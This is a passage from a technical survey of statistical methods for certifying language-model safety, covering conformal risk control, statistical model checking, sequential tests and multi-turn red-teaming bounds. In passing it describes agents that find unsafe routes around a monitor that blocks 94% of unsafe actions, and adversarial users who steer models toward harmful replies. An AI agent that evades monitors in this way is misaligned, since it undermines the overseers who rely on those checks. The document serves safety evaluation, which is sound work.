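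Some natural losses break the rule that more caution never increases the loss. If a system answers only when it is confident, raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among the remaining answers, because the removed answers may have been correct. Without the rule, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Two recent papers relax the rule. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from the stability of the procedure when one case is left out, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large compared with the number of settings considered. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure of this type.

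*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee with a separate confidence level, in the tradition of the tolerance regions that statisticians introduced in the 1940s. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the expected loss for each λ, then picks the least cautious λ for which the bound is below α both there and at every more cautious setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the chosen system is at most α.

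The choice of bound greatly affects the sample size needed. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average loss on n cases. Even if every observed loss is zero, certifying an expected loss of at most 1% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 15,000 cases with Hoeffding's inequality, but only 299 with the exact binomial bound, which applies to losses of 0 or 1. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact bound for binary losses and a bound that adapts to the variance for other losses.

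### The model and its wrapper

In all these methods, the developer chooses α and the calibration step adjusts the system until it meets the target. An evaluator therefore learns little about the underlying model from knowing that a system has 90% coverage. A filter that uses a weak model and one that uses a strong model can both be calibrated to miss 1% of harmful prompts. To tell the models apart, the evaluator needs to know how many harmless prompts each filter blocks, how large the prediction sets are, or how often the system declines to answer.

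The guarantee covers the model together with its wrapper, meaning the filter, prediction set or abstention rule that the developer has calibrated. It no longer applies if someone downloads the model's weights and runs them without the wrapper, or if the developer sells access to a version without it. This matters for evaluations meant to inform a decision about releasing the model itself.

The same statistics can support a claim about the bare model if nothing is left to tune. For failures scored as 0 or 1, the evaluator needs only the Clopper-Pearson bound. For graded harm, the evaluator instead uses the bounds that Bates and colleagues recommend.

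### Choosing a system prompt

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply these methods to language models. The method takes several candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It bounds a chosen measure of risk for each candidate and returns those with a bound below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it returns has a risk of at most α, so an organisation can then use the same data to pick the most helpful one.

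The measure of risk can be a quantile instead of an average. In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. They tested 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model, using 3,500 user queries from a public dataset. One automatic grader scored toxicity and another scored helpfulness. On held-out queries, the most helpful prompt overall violated the toxicity limit, while the most helpful prompt that passed the check stayed within it. With the first prompt, the response at the 92.5% point of the toxicity distribution advised putting a bomb in a roller coaster. With the second, the model refused the same request.

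This model's responses reach users without a filter or abstention rule, so the guarantee is close to one about the bare model. It applies to the model with a particular system prompt, on queries from the same distribution as the 3,500. It also allows 7.5% of responses to be arbitrarily toxic. The framework can instead bound the average toxicity of the worst responses, which would be better if a few extreme responses matter more than many mild ones.

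These guarantees also depend on the distribution of inputs. In a separate test, Zollo and colleagues calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries and compared it with the result on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. The actual median on those prompts was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound of 0.00078. Reweighting the data to account for the shift produced a bound that held, but at 0.0154 it was about twenty times as large.

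### When a system has to abstain

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studies systems that abstain unless a reliability score is high enough. The aim is to keep the error rate among the answers given to at most α. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, the paper offers the same kind of guarantee as Bates and colleagues, with a confidence level of 90%.

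Some targets are out of reach without abstaining. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and let p be the share of inputs that the system answers. The error rate is at most α on the answered inputs and at most 1 on the others, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and therefore 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

This abstention floor applies whenever μ is greater than α. For graded losses with a maximum M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator. Kotte's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news articles. To reach an error rate of 10%, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42%, which gives a floor of 35.6%. More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound cannot lower these floors.

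A system reaches the floor only if its reliability score ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. If the score is uninformative, abstaining removes the same proportion of correct and incorrect answers, so the error rate doesn't change. The best general score in the experiments was self-consistency, which measures how well repeated answers to the same input agree. Even on its best dataset, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 82% of the time.

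The experiments used six open models and eight datasets covering name extraction, data extraction, question answering and classification. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset and tested on the other 40%. The experiments covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20%. The most powerful of three bounds certified 80 of these combinations (11%), and all 80 stayed within their targets on the test data. Most of the rest involved tasks where the models' error rates were well above the targets. Current frontier models would make fewer errors on these tasks, but the floor follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model with μ above α.

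For rare safety failures, the floor is a minor obstacle. A model that responds harmfully to 3% of prompts could reach 1% by declining the right 2%. The hard part is finding a score that identifies those prompts.

The certificates did not hold when the dataset changed. When Kotte calibrated a system on one dataset and used it on another, the system missed its 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two it abstained on nearly every input. Adjusting the threshold during use still left 14 failures. A stricter monitor, which answered only when it could certify the error rate from the new data, had no violations. But it needed the true error on every input, including those on which the system abstained, so someone would have to check answers that users never saw.

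### How many responses before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times a user must send the same prompt to get an unsafe response. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. Their method gives each prompt x a lower bound L(x), aiming for T ≥ L(x) on at least 90% of new prompts. If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability 1 in 1,000, the first unsafe response takes 1,000 attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance of seeing one in the first 105. For that prompt alone, the highest bound that holds with at least 90% probability would be 106.

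The main difficulty is that most tests end before an unsafe response appears. Medical trials have the same problem when they end while most patients are still alive, so Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from survival analysis. They first train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, the distribution of the waiting time, which is the number of responses sampled until one is unsafe. They then randomly select calibration prompts and sample responses to each only up to a predicted waiting time, to avoid sampling more responses for longer waits. Prompts that were less likely to be selected get more weight in the calibration. The method requires the prompts to be i.i.d. but allows responses to the same prompt to depend on one another.

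The experiment used 99,442 sentences from a public dataset for measuring toxicity. Llama 3.2 1B completed each sentence from its first half, generating about 30 million responses in total, and an automatic classifier labelled them. Before calibration, the predictions were too cautious and covered more than 90% of prompts. A simple calibration method gave invalid and unstable bounds when the sampling budget was small. The full method kept coverage close to 90% at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew.

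The theorem behind the method is weaker than this result because it allows coverage to fall short of the target by an amount that depends on the weights and the number of calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues set aside 20% of their prompts for calibration, which makes the allowed shortfall at least three percentage points at 95% confidence. The bounds also concern only responses that the classifier would flag.

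This method calibrates the predictions without changing the model's responses. A model that often fails would receive low bounds, and the coverage would still be 90%. The bounds could help a provider decide which prompts need extra checks or a limit on repeated attempts. But the 90% is an average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for having especially high or low bounds. A provider would be making such a selection if it dropped its checks for the prompts with the highest bounds.

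## Theorems from computer science: statistical model checking

The scenario approach and conformal prediction give each case a single score, but many safety requirements concern the order of events in a conversation or in an AI agent's series of tool calls. Computer scientists write such requirements in formal languages and verify them by model checking. A model checker explores every state a system can reach and determines whether all of the system's runs satisfy a requirement. If the system behaves randomly, a probabilistic model checker calculates the exact probability that a run satisfies the requirement.

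Exhaustive search becomes impractical on large systems because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) shows this on a textbook problem in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. With 25 philosophers, the system has about 10^24 states. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, took 41 minutes to check that system and ran out of memory with 30 philosophers. Hérault and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random runs and checks the property on one run at a time, and it handled 100 philosophers in under two and a half hours.

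Their method is a form of statistical model checking. *Statistical model checking* (Legay, Lukina and colleagues, 2019) dates the field to 2002. That year, *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons) described a procedure that needs only a way to generate sample runs. The system can therefore be a black box or have infinitely many states, as Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking*. However, the answer has a known probability of being wrong.

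### Properties of whole runs

Temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as h, "the latest reply is harmful". It combines them with operators:

- X φ means that φ holds at the next step.
- F φ means that φ holds at some step.
- G φ means that φ holds at every step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies these operators to records of agents' tool calls. A number after the operator sets a time limit, so "no harmful reply within ten turns" becomes G≤10 ¬h, where h means "harmful reply" and ¬ means "not". Younes and Simmons add a required probability, so Pr≥0.99(G≤10 ¬h) means that at least 99% of conversations stay free of harmful replies for ten turns.

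A finished conversation either satisfies the formula or does not, so it counts as one trial, and the binomial bounds for single prompts apply unchanged. The conversations must be independent of each other, but the turns within one can depend on each other in any way. The result bounds the failure rate per conversation, which can be much higher than the rate per turn. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of a harmful reply, 9.6% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one.

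Formulas are easy to get wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that must authenticate before it accesses data. The obvious formula, (¬access) U authenticated, wrongly fails an agent that never authenticates and never accesses the data, because U requires authentication to happen eventually. The evaluator has to add "or G ¬access" to allow this case. The paper also reports that when language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

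Because an agent that does nothing satisfies most safety formulas, Dantas and colleagues favour the safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. In one study they review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

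Formulas also need a time limit. If the property is F done ("the agent eventually finishes"), an unfinished run doesn't show whether the property holds. PRISM cuts off each run at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided, according to the *Statistical Model Checking* page of its manual. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that needs no time limit but requires knowing the smallest transition probability in the system. That probability would be tiny for a language model, which gives almost every token some chance.

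### Estimating the probability

To estimate the probability that a run satisfies the formula, Hérault and colleagues generate N runs and take the share that do. If ε is now the margin of error, the estimate is within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ when

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. The 2004 paper's bound has a looser constant and would require eight times as many. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the system or the length of a run, so fifty-turn conversations need no more runs than single replies, although each run takes more compute. N grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Reducing δ from 5% to one in ten billion multiplies N by about six, whereas halving the margin multiplies it by four.

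Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against this formula because the Clopper-Pearson interval achieves the same margin with at most 9,701 runs, the number needed when half the runs fail. The interval is much narrower when failures are rare. This suits safety testing, where a margin of one percentage point is too wide to be of much use for a failure rate of 0.5%. With 9,701 runs and no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%.

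Budde and colleagues also show that the textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, can be badly wrong when runs have a numerical score. In their example, a large value occurs about once in a thousand runs and accounts for the whole average. The nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because most samples of 500 miss the large value. An evaluator who averages harm scores would face the same problem if rare disasters dominated the total.

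Thousands of runs may be impractical when each run calls a language model many times. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a 60-step simulation of a population in which a language model controls one agent. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At the slower speed, 9,701 runs would take 50 days.

### Wald's sequential test

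An evaluator who only has to accept or reject a system often needs far fewer runs. Younes and Simmons use a test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The evaluator names an acceptable failure rate, say 0.5%, and an unacceptable one, say 2%. The range between them is the indifference region, where either verdict will do. The evaluator also sets α, the probability of rejecting a system whose rate is 0.5%, and β, the probability of accepting one whose rate is 2%. In this example, both are 5%.

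After each run, the evaluator calculates how probable the results so far would be at a 2% failure rate and divides by how probable they would be at 0.5%. For m runs with f failures, this likelihood ratio is

Λ = (0.02/0.005)^f × (0.98/0.995)^(m−f).

If Λ is at most β/(1 − α), or 1/19, the evaluator accepts the lower rate. If Λ is at least (1 − β)/α, or 19, the evaluator accepts the higher rate. Otherwise the test continues. (Younes and Simmons, and later Legay and Delahaye, print these two verdicts the wrong way round.)

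Each clean run multiplies Λ by about 0.985, so 194 runs without a failure are enough to accept the lower rate. A failure multiplies Λ by 4, which takes about 91 clean runs to undo. With one failure, acceptance therefore takes 287 runs. Three failures in the first 82 runs lead to rejection.

A fixed test that allows no failures could rule out a 2% failure rate with only 149 runs, but it would reject 53% of systems with a true rate of 0.5%. The smallest fixed test that keeps both error rates within 5% takes 523 runs and accepts up to five failures. Wald's approximations put the average length of the sequential test at about 320 runs when the true rate is 0.5% and about 210 when it is 2%. No other sequential test with the same error rates has a lower average at those two rates. It can take longer when the true rate lies between them, and a single test can exceed 523 runs.

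Acceptance after 194 clean runs is evidence against a rate of 2%, but it does not show that the rate is as low as 0.5%. If the true rate is 1%, the error limits do not apply, and the test could easily either accept or reject.

Younes and Simmons also adapt the test to results that may be wrong. They needed this for formulas that contain other probabilistic formulas, but it also works for an imperfect grader. Suppose the grader misses up to 30% of failures and wrongly flags up to 0.5% of good runs. A system with a 2% failure rate might then appear to fail in only 1.4% of runs, and one with a 0.5% rate might appear to fail in almost 1%. These apparent rates are much closer together than the true ones, so accepting a system takes 723 clean runs instead of 194.

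### Stopping when the results look good

Instead of using Wald's test, an evaluator might calculate the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate after every run and stop once it falls below 2%. This invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the true rate is just above 2%. The evaluator could first get a false certificate after 149 runs with no failures, which has a probability of 4.9%. Otherwise, the evaluator continues and could get one after 236 runs with one failure, or after 313 runs with two. By run 313, the total probability of a false certificate is 9.3%. An evaluator who kept going indefinitely would almost certainly get one eventually.

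Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough can also bias the estimate, even though the evaluator isn't waiting for a favourable answer. The width of a Clopper-Pearson interval depends on the observed rate and is smallest near 0 and 1, so a lucky streak of clean runs ends the test before later failures can correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. Of the ten tools that accept a target margin for a probability, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. MultiVeStA, the tool behind the 20-run result in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, was not one of those two.

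Wald's test allows for checking the results repeatedly. If the true rate is 0.5%, the average of Λ is 1 after any number of runs, because weighting each possible result by its probability at 0.5% cancels the denominator of Λ and leaves the probabilities at 2%, which add up to 1. No stopping rule can raise this average. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 19 in at most one test in 19, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the system is at most 5.3%, however long the test lasts. The same argument with the ratio inverted limits the chance of wrongly accepting it. The actual error rates are often lower. Legay and Delahaye cite a simulation with targets of 20% and 10% in which the error rates were at most 17.5% and 8.2%.

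Estimation needs a different fix. The simplest is to set the number of runs in advance for the worst case, which gives the figure of 9,701. Budde and colleagues also suggest a two-step method, in which a small pilot uses part of δ to find a rough range for the rate. If the pilot uses one of δ's five percentage points and shows that the failure rate is below 5%, the main sample needs only about 2,100 runs for a margin of one point. A third option is to use a stricter confidence level for every check of the results, but the right level becomes very hard to calculate beyond a few hundred runs. Mohandas's bound for hallucinations, which stays valid no matter when sampling stops, avoids that calculation but needs many more samples.

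### Choices without a probability

All these calculations assume that chance alone determines how a run unfolds. A language model with fixed settings meets this condition because it draws each token from a definite distribution, but a user's choice of what to type comes with no probability distribution. Computer scientists call such choices nondeterministic, and a system that combines them with chance is a Markov decision process. Legay and Delahaye's survey includes "a big warning" that the sampling method cannot verify such systems.

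An exhaustive model checker can calculate the highest probability of failure over every possible way of making the choices a model leaves open, but sampling can't, because something has to make those choices before there is a run to observe. When it samples, PRISM makes them uniformly at random and displays a warning. Hérault and colleagues also let chance decide who moves next in their dining philosophers model, so their result for 100 philosophers does not cover a scheduler that tries to keep the philosophers from eating.

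A model's failure rate can range from nearly 0% to 100% depending on how the user chooses messages. Suppose a user picks one of five messages at each of six turns, which gives 15,625 possible scripts, and the model always produces a harmful reply to one script and never to the others. The failure rate is 0.0064% if the user chooses uniformly at random and 100% if the user knows the harmful script and follows it.

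An evaluator must therefore supply a rule for the user's choices. The rule turns the decision process into an ordinary random system, and the certificate covers the model together with that rule. Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the question-graph test that Chaudhary and colleagues encode in Lumos. A program picks a path through the graph, and the property being checked is that no reply along the path is harmful. The path doesn't depend on the model's replies, so this simulated user never follows up on a partial answer.

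A second language model could play the user and react to each reply. If its instructions and temperature are fixed and each conversation starts fresh, the conversations are independent samples from a fixed distribution, even though nobody can write that distribution down. The certificate then depends on how the simulated user behaves. A simulated user that gives up after the first refusal will never find failures that appear only after repeated requests. An automated attacker can also play the user, but the certificate then covers only that attacker.

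Records of real conversations contain real users' choices. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* describes how to draw conclusions from recorded runs alone, but recommends generating new runs where possible because only that gives full control over the error probability. The recorded users were also responding to the model they were talking to, and might have replied differently to a new model. For agents, the evaluator also needs rules for web pages and tool outputs.

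### Searching the tree of outputs

Exact calculation is sometimes possible for the model's side of a conversation, because anyone with the weights can compute the probability of every next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds a tree of possible continuations of one prompt and passes it to an exact model checker. A full tree would have thousands of branches at every token, so the tool keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping when their combined probability reaches α or when it has k of them. (Here α is a share of probability, not Wald's error rate.) The remaining tokens all lead to a dead-end state.

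One experiment checked how likely Mistral-7B was to lean towards male terms at some point in the five tokens after the prompt "The player won because". With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the tree had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took about 13 hours. The resulting probability was 3.65%. This is exact for the pruned tree, but keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps may retain only 33% of the total, and less wherever the limit of k applies first. If the discarded continuations count as having no male terms, 3.65% is a lower bound, and the true figure could in principle exceed 70%. Sampling 18,445 random continuations, or about 92,000 tokens, would estimate the probability for the unpruned model to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

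The tree is more useful for rare outputs. For Gemma-2B, it gave a 0.01% probability that the text would lean towards female terms, which would happen about once in 10,000 samples. But each probability applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms such as "athlete" and "jock", the probability of male terms changed considerably, so a claim about a region still needs a distribution over prompts.

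In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) include the discarded probability in an upper bound. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished continuation and can stop at any time with valid upper and lower bounds. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on responses of up to 32 tokens, and called a prompt risky if the model violated the property more than 10% of the time. For toxicity, the program identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget.

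However, that sampling method is a weak baseline. It adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws and does not use how often violations occur. The budget allowed at least 78 responses per prompt, and for three of the models, toxic responses made up well over half of the probability. An ordinary binomial bound on 78 responses would have identified most of those prompts as risky at a stated confidence level. The tree search has a clearer advantage when violations are too rare to appear in a sample, or when the evaluator wants certainty about a short response.

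In principle, a tree could also branch on a fixed set of user messages and give the worst case over all of them, which sampling cannot do. But the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the text, while the computation for a sampled run grows roughly in proportion to it. Gross and colleagues reached a length of ten tokens only by keeping at most three tokens at each step. For a conversation of several turns, sampling under a chosen rule for the user is the only practical method of these.

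## The three methods applied to the same test results

An evaluator can apply the scenario approach, conformal prediction and the binomial test behind statistical model checking to the same list of scores. Suppose the evaluator draws 299 prompts independently from an input distribution and samples one response to each. A grader then rates the severity of each response on a continuous scale from 0 to 10. In this invented data set, the four highest scores are 6.8, 6.1, 5.2 and 4.4.

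### Three calculations

For the binomial test, the evaluator decides before testing that any score above 7 is a failure. None of the 299 responses fails, and 0.99^299 is 4.95%, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

For the scenario approach, the evaluator sets no threshold in advance and takes the highest score, 6.8, as the limit. With one parameter, the scenario theorem gives the same figure of 4.95%, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of new responses would score above 6.8. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) uses this kind of calculation to bound a system's Value-at-Risk, a finance term for a quantile. Here, the 99th percentile of severity is at most 6.8, with 95% confidence.

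For conformal prediction with α = 1%, the threshold is the 297th smallest score, as it was for the filter calibrated on 299 prompts. Here that score is 5.2, and new responses exceed the threshold 1% of the time on average over calibration sets. From the Beta(297, 3) distribution, the probability that coverage falls below 99% is

Σ_{i=0}^{2} C(299,i) 0.01^i 0.99^(299−i) = 4.95% + 14.96% + 22.52% ≈ 42.4%.

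At 95% confidence, an evaluator could say only that at most 2.1% of new responses would exceed this threshold.

| | Binomial test | Scenario approach | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7, chosen before the test | 6.8, the highest score | 5.2, the third-highest score |
| Average share of new scores above the threshold | Fixed but unknown | 0.33% | 1% |
| Probability of getting a threshold that more than 1% of new scores exceed | Does not apply | 4.95% | 42.4% |
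| 95% upper bound on the share of new scores above the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Conformal prediction gives a lower threshold than the scenario approach because its guarantee is weaker. Here the scenario result also implies the binomial result, since every score above 7 is above 6.8. But if the evaluator had set the failure threshold at 5 in advance, three responses would have failed and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.6%. Knowing that few responses score above 6.8 would not lower that bound.

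### A conformal threshold solves a scenario program

The scenario and conformal thresholds both solve the problem of finding the smallest q such that all but r of the m scores are at most q. With r = 0 the solution is 6.8, and with r = 2 it is 5.2. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that setting r = m − ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉ gives the conformal threshold. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) also formulates conformal prediction as a scenario program in which the threshold is the only variable.

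Each time the evaluator drops the highest remaining score, the next one down becomes the only support constraint. The scenario bound then holds with equality, so for continuous scores

P(V > ε) = Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(m−i),

where V is the probability that a new score exceeds q. The mean of V is (r+1)/(m+1). Users of conformal prediction usually report this mean, whereas users of the scenario approach report the tail probability, but both figures describe the same distribution. An evaluator can calculate either one for any r.

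O'Sullivan and colleagues also derive a scenario result from conformal prediction. They add one new case to the m sampled cases of a scenario program that always has exactly d support constraints, then solve it again. The new case is a support constraint of the enlarged program if the old design failed it, but not if the old design handled it, because then the solution stays the same. The m + 1 cases are exchangeable, so the new one is among the d support constraints with probability d/(m+1). For the earlier five-parameter filter, tuned on 299 prompts, the average miss rate would therefore be at most 5/300, or 1.7%.

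Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends this argument to designs that drop awkward cases. A design can fail a new case only if, in the enlarged sample, that case is one of the r dropped cases or one of those that determine the design. The average failure probability is then at most (r+d)/(m+1), provided that removing any other case would leave the design unchanged. Calafiore does not derive a matching bound with a confidence level for such general procedures.

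Ordinary split conformal prediction calibrates one number, so a developer who also wants to tune the weights of four classifiers has to set aside separate data to do so. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) uses scenario theory to tune and calibrate several parameters on the same data. Each additional parameter requires more data. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 prompts with one parameter and 499 with five. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 and 913. In the paper's experiments, the version for convex problems consistently met its coverage target. Its coverage varied less between calibration runs than that of data-splitting methods, and in most settings its prediction sets were of similar size or smaller.

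### What the evaluator has to fix in advance

The formula for P(V > ε) matches the Clopper-Pearson bound for r failures, but in a binomial test the evaluator fixes the threshold in advance and counts the scores that exceed it. In the scenario and conformal calculations, the evaluator decides in advance how many scores may exceed the threshold, then uses the data to set it.

The formula does not justify choosing both after seeing the scores. For 299 prompts, the separate 95% bounds are 1.0% for r = 0, 1.6% for r = 1 and 2.1% for r = 2. The probability that at least one of these three bounds is wrong is about 9%, so an evaluator who picks one after seeing the scores cannot claim 95% confidence in it.

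Lin and Bansal (2023) made a related mistake in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They wanted to know how much of a region that a neural network had marked as safe really was safe. They sampled starting states from the region, counted the k that led to unsafe behaviour, and used k as the number of dropped cases in both theories. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that the scenario theorem requires this number to be fixed before sampling, whereas Lin and Bansal learned k from the sample. The paper also presents what Lin and Bansal believed was the first proof that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario program.

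Coppola and Mazo (2025) make the same objection to the conformal half of the argument in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. Lin and Bansal's numbers are still valid for any region fixed before sampling, because their formula for the bound is the Clopper-Pearson formula. In one example, Lin and Bansal found 731 unsafe states among 3,684,118 and concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region was safe. The binomial test supports that conclusion without either theory. It does not support their statement that the safe share follows a Beta distribution, because the safe share of a fixed region is a single unknown number.

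Coppola and Mazo also explain why a conformal guarantee is not an estimate of a failure rate. Suppose the grader scores each response 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, and the evaluator again uses the third-highest of 299 scores as the threshold. If at most two responses fail, the threshold is 0 and the method predicts that the next response will pass. If three or more fail, the threshold is 1 and the method predicts "pass or fail", which is always correct and so gives the evaluator no information.

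If the true failure rate is 2%, predicting a pass is correct 98% of the time, below the 99% target. But about 94% of test sets would contain at least three failures and lead to the empty prediction, which has 100% coverage. The method meets its guarantee by making the empty prediction often enough. An evaluator could use the method as a crude test by certifying the model only when the method predicts a pass. This test would wrongly certify a model with a failure rate just above 1% about 42% of the time.

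*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) repairs the conformal argument by dividing the allowed error δ equally among all possible failure counts, so that the bound holds whichever count occurs. For a test of 299 prompts with no failures, this would raise the 95% bound from 1.0% to 2.9%. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,500 test samples and a δ of one in a billion, the average bound rose from 2.26% to 2.80%. The binomial test needs no such correction, because the evaluator fixes the system and the definition of failure before testing.

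### Choosing a method

The binomial test is the best choice for rating a fixed model against a fixed standard. It works with any model and any grader that separates passes from failures, and it uses the failures the evaluator observes. A sequential version lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If people disagree about how severe a response must be to count as a failure, the evaluator can use the one-variable scenario program to report a high quantile of the scores with a confidence level.

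The scenario approach is most useful when a developer tunes a few parameters and the problem is convex, as with the five-parameter filter, because the developer can use the same data for both tuning and certification. This advantage can disappear in non-convex problems. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) estimated which states an oscillator could reach, using 3,000 simulated runs and a δ of one in a billion. A non-convex scenario method that used all the runs for both fitting and certification gave a bound of 3.5% and took about 22 minutes. Fitting the estimate on half the runs and applying the binomial test to the other half gave a bound of 1.8% in about 10 to 15 seconds.

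The split worked just as well in a second example, a model of a four-rotor drone. The best split gave a bound of 1.9%, compared with 5.1% for the scenario method, which took five and a half hours. Dietrich and colleagues reported all nine splits they tried, and because δ is so small, correcting for the choice of the best one would barely change its bound. But a very uneven split, which left only ten runs to test the oscillator estimate, gave a bound of 87%. For non-convex designs, including most trained neural networks, a separate test is therefore usually better when developers can easily generate more test cases.

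Conformal prediction gives an average guarantee about the next case, which is most meaningful when the developer recalibrates often. If a developer set a fresh threshold from 299 new prompts every week, and the prompts kept coming from the same distribution, they would miss an average of 1% of harmful prompts over many weeks. A developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year should choose a stricter α that gives a high-confidence guarantee.

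The choice between an average guarantee and a high-confidence one can matter more than the choice of theory. In another comparison, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak adjusted the boundary of an existing estimate using 1,047 samples and a 5% target. With conformal prediction, set to 5% on average, they left out 51 samples. With the scenario program, which had to keep the rate below 5% with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, they left out six. They used an approximate formula for the scenario program, and the exact one would have allowed 15 exclusions. Conformal prediction with a correspondingly stricter α would have given the same boundary as the scenario program from the same data, although Dietrich and colleagues conclude that it needs more data to give high-confidence bounds.

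### The same sampling assumption

All the high-confidence statements in this comparison require i.i.d. prompts. The average conformal guarantee requires only the weaker condition of exchangeability, which must hold for the new prompt together with the 299 test prompts.

Suppose the 299 prompts were 13 paraphrases of each of 23 independently drawn requests, and the model's responses to paraphrases of the same request got almost identical scores. The evaluator would then have about 23 independent observations. The 95% bound after a binomial test with no failures would be 12%, as would the scenario bound for the highest score. The three highest scores would all come from the same request, so a prompt based on a new request would exceed the conformal threshold whenever the new request ranked first among the 24. The probability of this is 1/24, or 4.2%, instead of the intended 1%.

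Drawing prompts independently but from the wrong distribution causes a different problem. Suppose all 299 prompts were in English, but a tenth of users write in another language, and half of the model's responses in that language score above 7. At least 5% of all responses to users would then be failures, yet the scores and all three calculations would be the same as before. If the evaluator had drawn the 299 prompts from the users' mix of languages, about 15 responses would have scored above 7.

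## Experiments that certify language models over prompt distributions

An evaluator who generates test prompts with a program knows the input distribution exactly, because the program defines it. The program can draw each prompt independently, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. Researchers have used such programs to publish confidence bounds on the failure rates of real language models. Three of the main experiments share an author, Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the bounds do not apply to newer versions.

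### Conversations drawn from a graph of questions

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used a framework called C3LLM to bound how often six models give dangerous help at some point in a five-turn conversation. They took 68 harmful goals from the public benchmark HarmBench, 28 on chemical and biological harms and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. These questions are the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if a standard text-similarity score for the pair is between 0.4 and 0.8, which connects related questions but not near-duplicates.

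Each conversation asks five different questions, and the program can pick them by any of four rules:

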